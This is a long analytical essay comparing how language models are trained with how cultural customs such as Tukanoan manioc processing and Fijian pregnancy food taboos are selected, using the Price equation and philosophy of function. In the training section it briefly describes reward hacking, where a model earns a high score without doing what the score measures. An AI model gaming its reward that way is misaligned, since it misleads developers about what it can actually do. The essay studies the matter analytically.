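# Whether AI training signals amount to selection by real-world outcomes

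## The question and the two processes it compares

A custom is a practice that people learn from one another over generations, often without knowing the reason for it. A common argument for following an unexplained custom is that people who kept harmful versions fared badly and others stopped copying them, so the customs that remain are at least not ruinous. Some writers extend this argument to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which also give advice whose basis the user often cannot check. These writers argue that training puts a model's beliefs through trial and error on an enormous scale and keeps what works.

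Suppose a woman moves to a village in the Colombian Amazon and learns to cook bitter manioc, also called cassava. Her mother-in-law tells her to let the grated root sit for two days before baking it, but can't say why. The same week, she asks an AI model how to keep the flour through the wet season, and it recommends a method and gives a reason she can't check. Both instructions take some effort to follow. To decide how far to trust each one, she could sensibly ask whether anything happened before it reached her that would have eliminated it if it were harmful.

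### How people keep and lose customs

The manioc half of the example is real. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution, describes it in *The Secret of Our Success*. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* excerpts the chapter. Bitter manioc releases hydrogen cyanide when people eat it. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root, boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The work takes the women about a quarter of their day. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent the immediate sickness, so a cook who dropped the other steps would see nothing wrong. Years or decades later, her family would develop symptoms of chronic poisoning, which can include goitre and paralysis of the legs.

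No cook could easily learn that from her own experience, but Henrich argues that she doesn't have to. Households prepare the root in slightly different ways, and children copy what others do. If they tend to copy the healthier and more successful households, the longer method spreads, even though nobody knows which of those households' many habits keeps them healthy. *Machine culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, gives the standard names for the parts of this process: variation (people do things differently), transmission (they learn from each other) and selection (some versions become more common because more people adopt them).

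Learners pass on a step nobody understands only if they copy it faithfully, and they mostly do. In the experiments Henrich reviews, children and adults who watched someone open a puzzle box repeated even the pointless steps, including when they were alone and when the experimenter had told them not to. This habit must preserve useless steps along with useful ones.

It is uncertain how much this explains. Brinkmann and colleagues list usefulness, popularity and fit with existing practices among the reasons people adopt a custom, and they note that customs also drift without selection. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Henrich calls "cultural evolution" a rather mysterious phrase. According to the review, trial and error and imitation of the successful must have played a part, but that is hardly a satisfying explanation.

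### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next piece. Developers make a model in stages, each time using a measured quantity, called a training signal, to change the parameters. The stages differ mainly in which quantity they use.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives text and assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Its error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports using 7.1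 trillion tokens to pretrain a fairly small open model. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text across all training stages of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026.

The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on the later stages, gives an example: when asked for the capital of France, such a model may respond with a question about the capital of Germany, because in its training text one quiz question usually follows another.

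Fine-tuning on examples deals with this. Developers keep the same next-token loss but apply it to requests paired with good responses (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant from 2022, used roughly 13,000 such examples, all written by people. Millions are now common. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model fine-tuned on 9.01 million examples from public collections, many with answers written by other AI models. A model learns to produce the kind of answer its examples contain, whether a person or another model wrote it.

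In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the mathematics and science stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues had the model write sixteen answers to every prompt and scored each against the others. If four pass and twelve fail, training pushes the model towards the four. If all sixteen fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the team discarded the prompt. This looks a good deal like variation and selection, though the variants are limited to what the model itself produces. In Verma's own runs, reinforcement learning mostly made existing good attempts more frequent. First-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

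The reward can come from rater approval, a judgement of how good an answer looks. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual sequence. People rank several of a model's outputs, developers combine the rankings, and a second model, the reward model, scores outputs in the raters' place while reinforcement learning adjusts the first model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 mentions workers from data-work platforms who do "preference selection", among other tasks.

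The reward can also come from an automatic check, and developers then call it a verifiable reward. Rufus-Air's training included 121,161 mathematics, science and puzzle prompts whose answers a program could mark. For another 29,405 programming problems, the reward was 1 if the model's code passed every selected test and 0 otherwise. Three further stages gave the model tools and multi-step tasks. Chang and colleagues used a reward model only at the end, on 75,815 conversational prompts for which no such check exists. They put it last because learned rewards are especially open to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Verma adds that an automatic checker can still check the wrong thing, even though flattery has no effect on it.

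In that last stage, every score came from an existing reward model, which scored each answer as soon as it was written, before anyone could have acted on it.

### The case that AI learns as traditions do

The most direct argument that the two processes are alike comes from the machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask, in *The unreasonable effectiveness of irrational intelligence*. Jews washed their hands before meals thousands of years before germ theory, because scripture told them to, and by Trask's account those who did so tended to fare better. In the 1960s and 1970s, AI researchers tried to build intelligence out of logical rules, and failed. The systems that work start as a nearly random function that guesses, is tested, and changes when it does badly, a few trillion times over. Trask writes that a belief stays in the network "exactly as long as it lowers the loss", and nothing in the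 process follows from a principle.

His other main example is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. Brinkmann and colleagues report that AlphaGo estimated a human would play it one time in 10,000. Trask argues that the program could not have justified the move in terms of Go theory, because it had found the move by playing a huge number of games and keeping what won. That description is fair, though AlphaGo started by imitating human games and only then played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and still rediscovered human strategies and went beyond them.

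Both examples rest on Trask's view that a scientific study quickly tests a narrow claim "on a slice" of life, while a tradition tests a whole way of living by whether its followers survive famine and war and raise children. He cites research that found parents less happy than non-parents, a finding that weakened once researchers controlled for other factors and used broader measures. Traditions had encouraged people to have children all along. Trask concedes that science is faster, needs far less data and is responsible for most of the modern world. But he says AI resembles tradition in this trade-off.

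*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives formal support to the idea that long selection can preserve behaviour that a short trial would eliminate. It models a population of copies of an AI agent, all facing the same situation in each generation. The environment rewards finishing a task in 80 percent of generations and obeying a rule of conduct in the other 20 percent. Copies that choose the wrong action leave no successors. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80 percent of the time, but a population that does this dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. If a share *p* of the copies choose the task, long-run growth is, up to a constant, 0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.8. A copy that follows this mixture succeeds only 68 percent of the time, so its behaviour looks wasteful to anyone watching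 for only a generation or two.

The same model also poses a problem for Trask, though. In a test environment that rewards only finishing tasks, the task-only policy wins easily. When the agents move to an environment where conduct sometimes counts, that policy is eliminated the first time it does. Brennan and colleagues conclude that a badly designed environment can shape agents towards bad behaviour as effectively as a good one shapes them towards good behaviour. The fact that something survived selection is therefore not very informative unless we also know what the environment rewarded.

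This is where I think Trask's argument needs more than it supplies.

He describes a network's guess as meeting "the world", and treats lowering the loss, earning reward and surviving as much the same test. They are nearly the same for AlphaGo, because its training rewarded winning, which is what a Go player wants. Pretraining, however, compares the guess with the next token of a text that somebody wrote, so a model can lower its loss by predicting bad advice that many people have written down.

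Other writers compare generative AI to tradition for reasons that do not depend on selection. *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026) calls it "mechanized/prosthetic tradition", arguing that human culture relies largely on inherited formulas and that these systems generate text from them. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes large models as a way to use information that other people have accumulated. If that is right, a custom can keep its justification when a model repeats it. For example, if a model accurately copies the two-day rule for manioc from its training text, the rule still has the support of whatever selection originally produced it. Training does not further test how the rule affects anyone's health.

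### The argument against

The opposing case fits into two premises and a conclusion:

1. An unexplained custom earns trust so far as its harmful variants disappeared because of their effects on the people who followed them.
2. Training signals mostly do not measure the effects of following a model's advice.
3. So a model's output does not earn trust in that way.

Both premises are matters of degree, and both need testing, custom by custom and training signal by training signal.

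The first is plausible for manioc and much less so for a custom that spread because a prestigious family practised it. Even where selection did occur, it supports only a narrow kind of trust. The University of Notre Dame page objects to Henrich that practices which help a community survive and reproduce need not be more moral, truthful, pleasant or efficient than the alternatives. There is good reason to think the Tukanoan method is safe, but no comparable reason to think it is the best use of a quarter of a woman's day.

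The second premise includes the word "mostly" because some training signals do depend on what happens when an answer is used. When a software test runs the model's code, the reward depends on what the code does. Anthropic may train on conversations that users report through its thumbs and feedback buttons, and some of those users may have tried the advice first. The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton want to go much further and base rewards on the consequences of an action instead of a human's prejudgement of it. The premise becomes weaker as training moves in that direction.

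The conclusion rules out only one reason to trust the model's method. The woman with the flour can still try it on a small batch or ask someone who has used it. But if the second premise holds for this kind of advice, she can't take the amount of training as evidence that methods that spoiled other people's flour have already been eliminated.

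## What counts as selection by outcomes

A useful definition of selection by outcomes has to separate practices that disappear because of their results from those that disappear for other reasons. A bad way of storing flour can die out because the families who used it went hungry and their neighbours stopped copying them. It can also die out because it sounded foolish and nobody tried it, or because the only family that used it moved away. Its disappearance is evidence about how well it kept flour only if spoiled flour was the cause.

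### The definition

The philosopher Justin Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, finds the same pattern in natural selection, in learning by trial and error, and in how the immune system multiplies antibodies that happen to match an infection. Selection requires that members of a population vary, that some variants are copied or retained more than others, and that this happens because of the differences between them. The family that moved away doesn't meet the last condition, since it would have left however it stored its flour.

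Selection by outcomes also requires that the event deciding which variants persist be an effect of using the variant. The rejection of the method that sounded foolish does not meet this requirement, because listeners were responding to a description of the method and not to flour it had spoiled.

The outcome that selects for a behavior is easy to confuse with the cue that triggers it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a frog snaps at small black things that fly past. The habit lasted because most of those things were flies, which kept the frog's ancestors fed. A frog that catches something black but inedible has therefore failed, even though it made the right movement.

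Selection by outcomes also requires that what happens after a variant goes into use changes the system that chose the action. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, uses a language model to break a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, which a robot then carries out. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded. The paper contrasts SayCan with an agent that learned the names of objects in a virtual room and then earned a reward for picking up the one it was told to, so the results of its actions changed the agent itself.

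### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price published an equation in the early 1970s for how much selection changes an average. Each variant has a value *z* for the quantity of interest, which here is its outcome, and a weight *w* for how strongly it is retained. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives the usual definition of *w*: the number of a variant's kind afterwards, divided by the number before. The quantity *z* can be anything measurable, and researchers have applied the equation to cooperation, to ecology and even to the selection of music loops. If every variant keeps its own *z* as people pass it on, then

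change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean *w*

Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance, the average of the product *wz* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*. It is positive when variants with better outcomes tend to have higher weights. The full equation has a second term for changes during transmission, as when a learner forgets a step. Leaving it out means assuming that copying is faithful.

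Suppose a third of the households in a village use each of three ways of storing flour. Method A makes the people who eat the flour slightly ill, which counts as a health value of −1. Method B has no effect, and method C improves health by 1. Method A is also the least work, so people like it best. For every ten households that use it this year, twelve will use it next year. Method B stays at ten and method C falls to eight. The weights are therefore 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, with a mean of 1, and the change in mean health is

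(1.2 × −1 + 1.0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1) / 3 = −0.133

If people instead copied whoever was healthiest, the weights might run the other way.

| | Health value | Share before | Share after, weights follow approval | Share after, weights reversed | Share after, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | −1 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| Method B | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Method C | +1 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 40.0% | 33.3% |
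| Mean health | | 0 | −0.133 | +0.133 | 0 |

Selection is equally strong whether the weights follow approval or the reverse of approval, but health moves in opposite directions in the two cases. If approval kept setting the weights for ten years, about 85 percent of households would use method A and mean health would fall to −0.83.

Meanwhile approval would have risen, with the average weight going from 1 to about 1.027 in the first year alone. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the general result, which goes back to the biologist R. A. Fisher. When *z* is *w* itself, the covariance becomes the variance of *w*, which is never negative. So with faithful copying and fixed weights, selection never lowers the average of whatever governs retention. We should expect approval to rise whether health is improving or collapsing, so rising approval is poor evidence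 about health.

The covariance in the equation also doesn't show causation, which matters for customs. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes that the trait may cause the success, the success may cause the trait, or some other factor may cause both. Suppose the households with the best land are healthier and happen to keep flour in clay jars, which have no effect on health. If everyone copies healthy households, jars spread, and their spread covaries with health. But the new jar owners still have poor land and are no healthier, so the transmission term cancels the gain that the covariance predicts. To avoid this, *z* has to be the effect of following a method, rather than the health of the people who happen to follow it.

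### Stand-in selectors

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that organisms mostly use what he called vicarious selectors, or stand-in selectors, to detect dangers without dying from them. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, explains that an internal test eliminates a dangerous action before the organism carries it out, so the organism does not die from trying it. Pain makes a child drop a hot pan long before the burn could kill her, and taste makes people spit out many poisons, though it is an incomplete guide to whether cassava is safe.

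A stand-in selector's reliability must have a source. In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell (2003) argue that without selection acting on it, a process can regularly satisfy a criterion only through luck or prior guidance, and that this guidance must itself come from luck or earlier selection. On this account, pain is a good guide to injury because earlier animals that felt it at the wrong times did worse, and some died.

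The Price equation gives this dependence exactly. Suppose retention follows a proxy *p*, such as pain or approval, so that *w* = *a* + *bp*, where *a* and *b* are constants. Then Cov(*w*, *z*) equals *b* times Cov(*p*, *z*). Selection on the proxy therefore favors the outcome only to the extent that the two covary, and it selects for harm if their covariance is negative. In the village, approval of +1, 0 and −1 for the three methods, with *b* at 0.2, reproduces the fall of 0.133. A reward model adds a second proxy, since it stands in for raters whose approval is already one.

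A proxy can stop covarying with the outcome it stands for when circumstances change. Garson, discussing a different problem, mentions that the brain's reward system may have evolved to make animals pursue food and sex, but that animals can also learn to pursue cocaine because of it. Cocaine produces the internal reward without the benefit that once came with it.

A proxy can also stop covarying with the outcome because of earlier selection on it. A household that throws out musty flour gets rid of a lot of spoiled flour, and what remains all smells fine. If some of it contains an odourless toxin, smell no longer covaries with harm in the remaining flour, and more sniffing won't detect the toxin. So a proxy's past success doesn't show that further selection on it will help.

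### Is gradient descent selection at all?

A more basic objection to Trask's comparison is that a model in training does not compete with other models. The developer alters a single set of parameters, so nothing reproduces or dies.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by calculating, for each batch of text, how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly different, and adjusting all the parameters accordingly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress how unlike evolution this is in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection gained only a handful of bits of information per generation of our ancestors and had to fit everything into a genome of about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent calculates a separate adjustment for each of billions or trillions of parameters at every batch. Yudkowsky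 and Soares class both as processes that blindly adjust inner parts to produce a required outward behaviour, but they expect that the two would produce different minds even in identical environments.

Selection is nevertheless closely related mathematically to a gradient step, as Frank (2025) shows in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. Suppose the members of a population differ in some parameter θ, and their weights *w* are scaled to have a mean of 1. By the Price equation, selection changes the mean of θ by Cov(*w*, θ), which equals the slope of a line fitted to *w* against θ, multiplied by the variance of θ. As the population shrinks towards a single point, the slope, which came from comparing different individuals, becomes the gradient at that point. The variance, which had determined how far the population could move, shrinks to zero,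 so the algorithm has to supply a step size in its place. The change in θ is then the step size times the gradient, which is a gradient step.

One can treat gradient descent as selection among hypothetical, nearly identical models. Frank adds that ordinary training partly resembles selection in a population, because it averages gradients over a batch of examples. Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, also combines gradients from recent training steps.

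Frank describes the law as a way of dividing change into parts and explicitly says that it is not an empirical hypothesis. Newton's method for finding the minimum of a function also fits it, as does Bayesian updating of beliefs. Fitting the law therefore doesn't show that a process has removed harmful results. The derivation shows that gradient descent has the form of selection on the loss, but it doesn't show that a low loss goes with good outcomes.

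### Retention without reproduction

Garson approaches the objection from biology. Philosophers often explain what a trait is for by asking why natural selection favoured it. If one current theory is right, for example, zebras have stripes because stripes deterred biting flies. Most of these philosophers required the trait to belong to something that gets copied. Garson thinks this requirement is arbitrary and that it is enough for one thing to persist at another's expense.

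Garson's main example is the connections between neurons, which don't reproduce. When experimenters deprived a newborn kitten of sight in one eye, most neurons in part of its visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye, and stayed that way after the kitten could use both. But when they deprived a kitten of sight in both eyes, the neurons still responded normally to either eye. Disuse alone can't explain the difference, so the researchers inferred that connections from the working eye had outcompeted those from the deprived eye. But if two neurons strengthen their connection merely because they often fire together, and nothing loses out, Garson says no selection has occurred.

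Critics objected with the example of rocks on a beach. Surf wears away the soft rocks and leaves the hard ones, which looks like differential retention, yet nobody thinks that hardness has a purpose or that an eroded rock has malfunctioned. Garson replied that scattered rocks are not a population, because one rock's erosion doesn't affect another's. The critics then gave examples of rocks that grind each other down, in a pile, a rockfall and a tumbler. Garson now requires the members of a population to affect each other's prospects through their use of common resources, as animals do when they share a pool of water. He also points out that requiring reproduction would not have prevented such counterexamples, because clay crystals can arguably undergo a form of natural selection and they have no purposes either.

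A language model seems to meet even the stricter requirement. Its probabilities for the next token must add up to one, so training can make one continuation more likely only by making others less likely. The competition is more literal in reinforcement learning when each answer is scored against competing answers, as with Rufus-Air.

For the question of trust, however, the rocks can count as selected. Somebody who needs a hard rock has good reason to pick one that has lain in the surf for a century, whatever philosophers conclude about its purpose, because the waves would have worn down a soft one. Garson takes no position on how to define natural selection, and Bickhard and Campbell think explanations of this kind need not match biological details such as the distinction between genes and bodies. The lack of a reproducing population is therefore a weak objection to Trask.

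### Whether feedback connects a model to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask a related question in order to determine whether a language model's internal states are about things in the world or only about other words. On the theories they draw on, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and its history gave it the function of doing so. For example, certain neurons in the visual cortex represent edges because evolution retained them for detecting edges, so it is an error if they fire when there is no edge.

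By this standard, training a model to predict text gives it a function within language, which is to predict the right token. When developers train a model on human feedback, they commonly ask raters to judge whether its answers are truthful, among other things, and truth depends on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model trained this way acquires the function of producing true statements, so a false statement counts as a failure. More tentatively, they allow that a model could acquire functions of this kind from examples in a prompt, or from records of a game whose rules it has to work out. In the 2023 text, they call it "less clear" whether training is the right kind of selection process, and they base their argument on learning instead.

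*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* gives the causal argument more directly. Suppose Poland changed its capital but most people kept writing that it was Warsaw. "Warsaw" would then be a false answer but still the best prediction of what people write. Pretraining would not penalise it, whereas a rater who knew the facts would mark it down because it was false.

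*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) objects that human feedback is a relatively marginal step. GPT-3 was already impressive without it, so it would be odd if a model's words meant nothing until this step. The paper adds that a model could learn to predict, presumably well, an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the relevant kind of grounding is connection to things in the world, but says the problem remains unsolved.

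Whoever is right about meaning, the argument gives only limited help in deciding whether to trust a model's answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that accuracy is irrelevant to whether a system has a representational function. Prey animals often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. A model could likewise have the function of telling the truth and often fail at it. A version of the objection about marginal steps also applies here. If most of what a model has learned comes from pretraining, raters have tested only a small part of it. Raters also usually mark answers as true without having acted on them.

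### The comparison with breeding

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as "a form of artificial selection". This seems a better comparison than natural selection, because developers choose the text, the tasks and the reward, much as a breeder chooses which animals will mate instead of leaving it to survival.

Breeders differ in what they base that choice on, though. Some have picked pugs for their flat faces and also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Breathing affected which dogs were bred only where a judge noticed it or a dog became too ill to breed. A shepherd who keeps the pups of whichever dog worked the flock best last winter is choosing after a winter of actual work. Both are artificial selection, but only the shepherd's comes close to selection by outcomes, at least for herding. So human judgement does not by itself disqualify a training signal. It matters whether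 the judgement comes after the advice has had its effects, and whether the judge can see them.

The comparison with dog breeding makes AI training look closer to selection by real-world outcomes than it is in one respect. Even with a careless breeder, a puppy has to live long enough to breed, so natural selection still removes the worst failures. When training rewards an answer before anyone acts on it, no similar check removes the worst advice, so an answer that would poison everyone who followed it can earn a high reward.

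### Five questions for any signal

The same five questions apply to a custom and to a training signal.

1. What varies? Selection can only favour variants that exist. If all the answers a model writes recommend the same bad jar, no reward can move it towards a better one.
2. What event decides which variants persist? This may be a death, a neighbour's decision to copy, a match with the next token, a rater's preference or a passed test.
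3. Is that event an effect of somebody following the advice? If it isn't, it is a proxy, and we need some reason to think that it covaries with the outcome among the variants now in play.
4. How long after the advice does the event come? A harm that appears later can't influence it directly. It can do so only through some earlier sign that happens to go with the harm.
5. Which harms can the event register? If a way of treating flour poisons a stream and the people who drink from it live in the next village, the households that use it look as healthy as ever, and their neighbours go on copying them.

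## How far health and survival selected customs

A harmful custom can disappear in three ways. The people who keep it may die young or raise fewer children, so fewer learners grow up with it. They may survive but look sickly or do badly, so others copy somebody else. Or the whole group that keeps it may shrink, break up or join its neighbours, and the custom is lost. Each can count as selection by outcomes, but they respond to different harms and work at very different speeds.

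Deaths and missing births change a custom without anyone judging it. Copying depends on judgement, but usually of the person rather than the custom. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe an Inuit hunter who copies the thickness, taper and sinew plait of his uncle's bow, although only the plait makes it shoot farther. Copying in this way also spreads harmful practices when they carry prestige. Boyd and colleagues suggest this may be why some people risk their lives to climb icy mountains.

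Admiration therefore stands in for health and survival in selecting customs. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020), a review, makes a related point about whole groups. When people imitate a more successful group, some customs spread at the expense of others without anyone having to die or have fewer children. A custom can spread this way without making anyone healthier, as the clay jars did.

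### Food taboos in Fiji

Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, tested whether a set of food rules protects the women who follow them. They studied three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where reef fish are the main source of protein and some of the fish are poisonous. The most common poisoning, ciguatera, comes from a microscopic organism that lives among seaweed. Its toxins build up along the food chain and reach dangerous levels mostly in large predatory fish. The toxins cause diarrhoea and nerve symptoms that can last for months, and are occasionally fatal. They can also harm a foetus or reach a baby through breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 percent reported having been poisoned at least once.

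A single meal is usually safe, though, because most fish of the risky kinds carry too little poison to make anyone ill. The villagers eat these fish regularly, and they prize turtle and moray eel.

The researchers read women a list of 17 foods and asked which were taboo during pregnancy and breastfeeding. For pregnancy, over 87 percent named each of the five most dangerous items: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. Fewer than 5 percent named staples such as yams, fruit and cassava. Between 13 and 37 percent named octopus, porcupine fish, freshwater eel, meat from land animals and spices. Most of these are harmless, but parts of the porcupine fish are extremely toxic, so the cook has to know how to prepare it.

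To see whether the taboos made any difference, Henrich and Henrich interviewed 75 women about their 269 pregnancies and compared how often the same women had suffered fish poisoning at different times in their lives.

| Period of life | Fish poisonings per year | Compared with ordinary adult life |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 | |
| Pregnancy | 0.043 | 39% lower |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | 31% lower |
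| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | 61% lower |

The last 28 weeks get their own row because many women feel sick in early pregnancy and can't stand the smell of any fish. That aversion lowers the poisoning rate with or without a taboo. Henrich and Henrich leave out the early weeks in their main result for pregnancy, a 30 percent reduction.

Even so, they say these figures don't prove the taboos cause the drop. The figures come from memory, sometimes of pregnancies many years earlier. Almost all the women kept the taboos, which leaves few who didn't for comparison. Pregnant and breastfeeding women may also eat differently for other reasons. That explanation fits poorly with breastfeeding women, who need more food and report craving fish, yet have the lowest rate of all.

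The breastfeeding figure is also odd because women observe fewer taboos then. Most drop the one on turtle, and only a slim majority keep the one on shark. If the taboos alone determined the rates, pregnancy should be the safer period. Henrich and Henrich think women resist the toxins better after pregnancy, which is plausible, but it means the rates reflect both what women ate and how their bodies reacted to it.

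The numbers of poisonings are also small. The women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant, or about 200 years in total, so a rate of 0.043 a year implies roughly nine poisonings where the ordinary rate would have produced fourteen. They had spent another 4.7 years each breastfeeding. If the taboos caused the entire drop in both periods, they saved the average woman about 0.27 poisonings over her lifetime, or one for every three or four women. Most women could have broken the taboos throughout their lives without noticing any difference, so it is hard to see how anyone could have learned the rules by testing them on herself. Selection would also have been weak, unless a poisoning during pregnancy often ended the pregnancy or badly damaged the child.

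### Why the taboos fit the fish

Henrich and Henrich asked 44 women how they had learned the taboos. Most named a mother, grandmother or mother-in-law. Almost a third mentioned elders outside the close family, and almost a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, or wise women, whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine, birth and child care. Fewer than 5 percent mentioned anything they had experienced or observed themselves.

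The proposed explanation is that a girl first learns from her family, because that is easy, and sometimes switches if a respected older woman does something different. If girls learned only from their families, mistakes would accumulate over the generations unless they did so much damage that natural selection removed them. But if even a small share of learners correct what they learned by copying these respected women, the village can stay close to the best set of rules. Boyd and colleagues likewise credit the pattern to learning from prestigious women. Henrich and Henrich allow that natural selection on customs may also have contributed, since models that include it could fit their data too.

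The explanation assumes that the women whom others respect really do have better practices, a gap the researchers acknowledge in a note. Villagers largely agreed on who the wise women were, and one person received 60 nominations while 111 people received none. Age, a reputation for knowing medicinal plants, and schooling all predicted how many nominations a woman got. None of these measures the health of her children or how often she had eaten a bad fish. Age comes closest, because an old woman has at least lived a long time while following her own practices.

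The taboos may also have a simpler origin. Fish poisoning is common on Yasawa, adults recognise it, and Fijian has a name for it, *ika gaga*. Someone might once have reasoned that a fish that sometimes makes a grown man ill is bad to eat while pregnant, and others might have kept the rule but forgotten the reason. Boyd and colleagues point out that women who share the taboos now give quite different explanations for them, but this is little evidence of how the taboos began, because they are at least several decades old. In the early 1930s an anthropologist recorded pregnancy taboos on sea turtle and moray eel at the opposite end of the Fijian islands, under the same Fijian name.

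The taboos on harmless foods show how a rule can spread even though the food poisons no one. Freshwater eels are not toxic, but villagers consider them very similar to morays. Henrich and Henrich suspected that women who had been taught unclearly extended the moray taboo to freshwater eels. If so, those women should also be less sure of the other rules, and their answers about the remaining foods did match the majority's less often (87 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for women without the freshwater eel taboo). Octopus may be suspect because it is hard to classify. When the researchers asked 140 adults about squid and octopus, 44 percent called them fish and 39 percent put them with other animals. Because an unnecessary taboo deprives a pregnant woman of only a few meals, other people's choices about whom to copy probably don't correct it.

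Pregnancy taboos elsewhere give less reason for confidence that health and survival selected them. Maggiulli, Ranaivoarisoa and colleagues (2025), in *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link Between Subsistence Patterns*, analysed interviews with 299 women, 100 of whom reported no taboos. The others reported 377 taboos, 74 percent of which they attributed to fear of a big baby or a difficult delivery. Farmers gave this reason especially often, and obstructed labour is common in Madagascar's farming regions, so these taboos do seem to respond to a real local danger. However, people can adopt a custom because they fear a danger, even if the custom's effects have never been tested. The birth weights mothers remembered did not differ significantly between farmers and fishers, but this comparison can't show whether avoiding a food made any baby smaller. About 11 percent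 of the babies weighed less than 2.5 kilograms, so a taboo that did keep babies small could also cause harm.

### Cassava and the taste of the bread

The Tukanoan method of processing bitter manioc, or cassava, has become the usual example of a custom whose benefit nobody could see. The evidence that it works is good. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide in the root during processing and found that it fell at each stage until a negligible amount was left. Henrich relies on those measurements and adds that, because the method works, Tukanoans would rarely have seen the slow poisoning it prevents. He concludes that the full method survived because people trusted what they inherited, even where their own experience gave them no reason to continue.

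Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, accept the chemistry but dispute the conclusion. They separate the steps up to and including boiling from the wait that follows, when the fibre and starch sit for a few days. The early steps take most of the work, but a cook notices their benefits at once. Mercier and Morin emailed Dufour to ask whether the wait affected the taste. She replied that it improves fermentation and texture and gives the bread a more sourdough taste, and that people often commented on how well a woman made bread. She described the last steps as "costly in time, but not effort".

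If that is right, a cook who skipped the wait would find out at the next meal, when her family complained about the bread.

Mercier and Morin admit that the custom may have produced the preference. People might have waited because their parents did, and then come to like sour bread because they ate it. They suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from several cultures to see whether most prefer the fermented one. That result would make their explanation more likely, but its absence wouldn't refute the explanation, because a local taste can preserve a method once it exists. Tastes can follow customs. Boyd and colleagues describe how people learn to enjoy chillies, which are painful to infants and other primates but probably protected people who ate them with meat from food-borne disease.

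On either account, approval of the bread now helps to keep the cyanide out, because the wait that sours the dough also removes the remaining poison. In the terms of the Price equation, taste and health covary among the methods that Tukanoan cooks use, but they need not covary among other methods. If a cook soured the dough with vinegar and baked it the same day, her family might praise the bread as much as before while eating more cyanide. A custom can therefore be safe because people kept what they immediately liked in a setting where what they liked happened to be good for them, even if death and illness played little part in its selection.

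The protection can fail suddenly, as it did in Mozambique in 1981. Hans Rosling, a Swedish doctor who was working there, describes the outbreak in his book *Factfulness*, in a passage that a reader posted under Mercier and Morin's essay. Local people knew that cassava needed three days of processing. Rosling writes that, because they had always done so, nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. That year the harvest was terrible and the government was paying record prices for processed cassava. Poor farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. Rosling traced an outbreak of paralysis to this.

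The outbreak supports part of Henrich's argument, since people who follow a custom that works don't see the harm it prevents, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the two-day wait. Mercier replied to the reader that these people had eaten unprocessed roots and seemed to have acute symptoms, whereas Henrich's argument depends on the slow damage from skipping only the last steps. The farmers also still believed in the rule, but they were hungry and had something to gain by breaking it. Past selection on a custom, however strong, doesn't protect people who are too hard-pressed to follow it.

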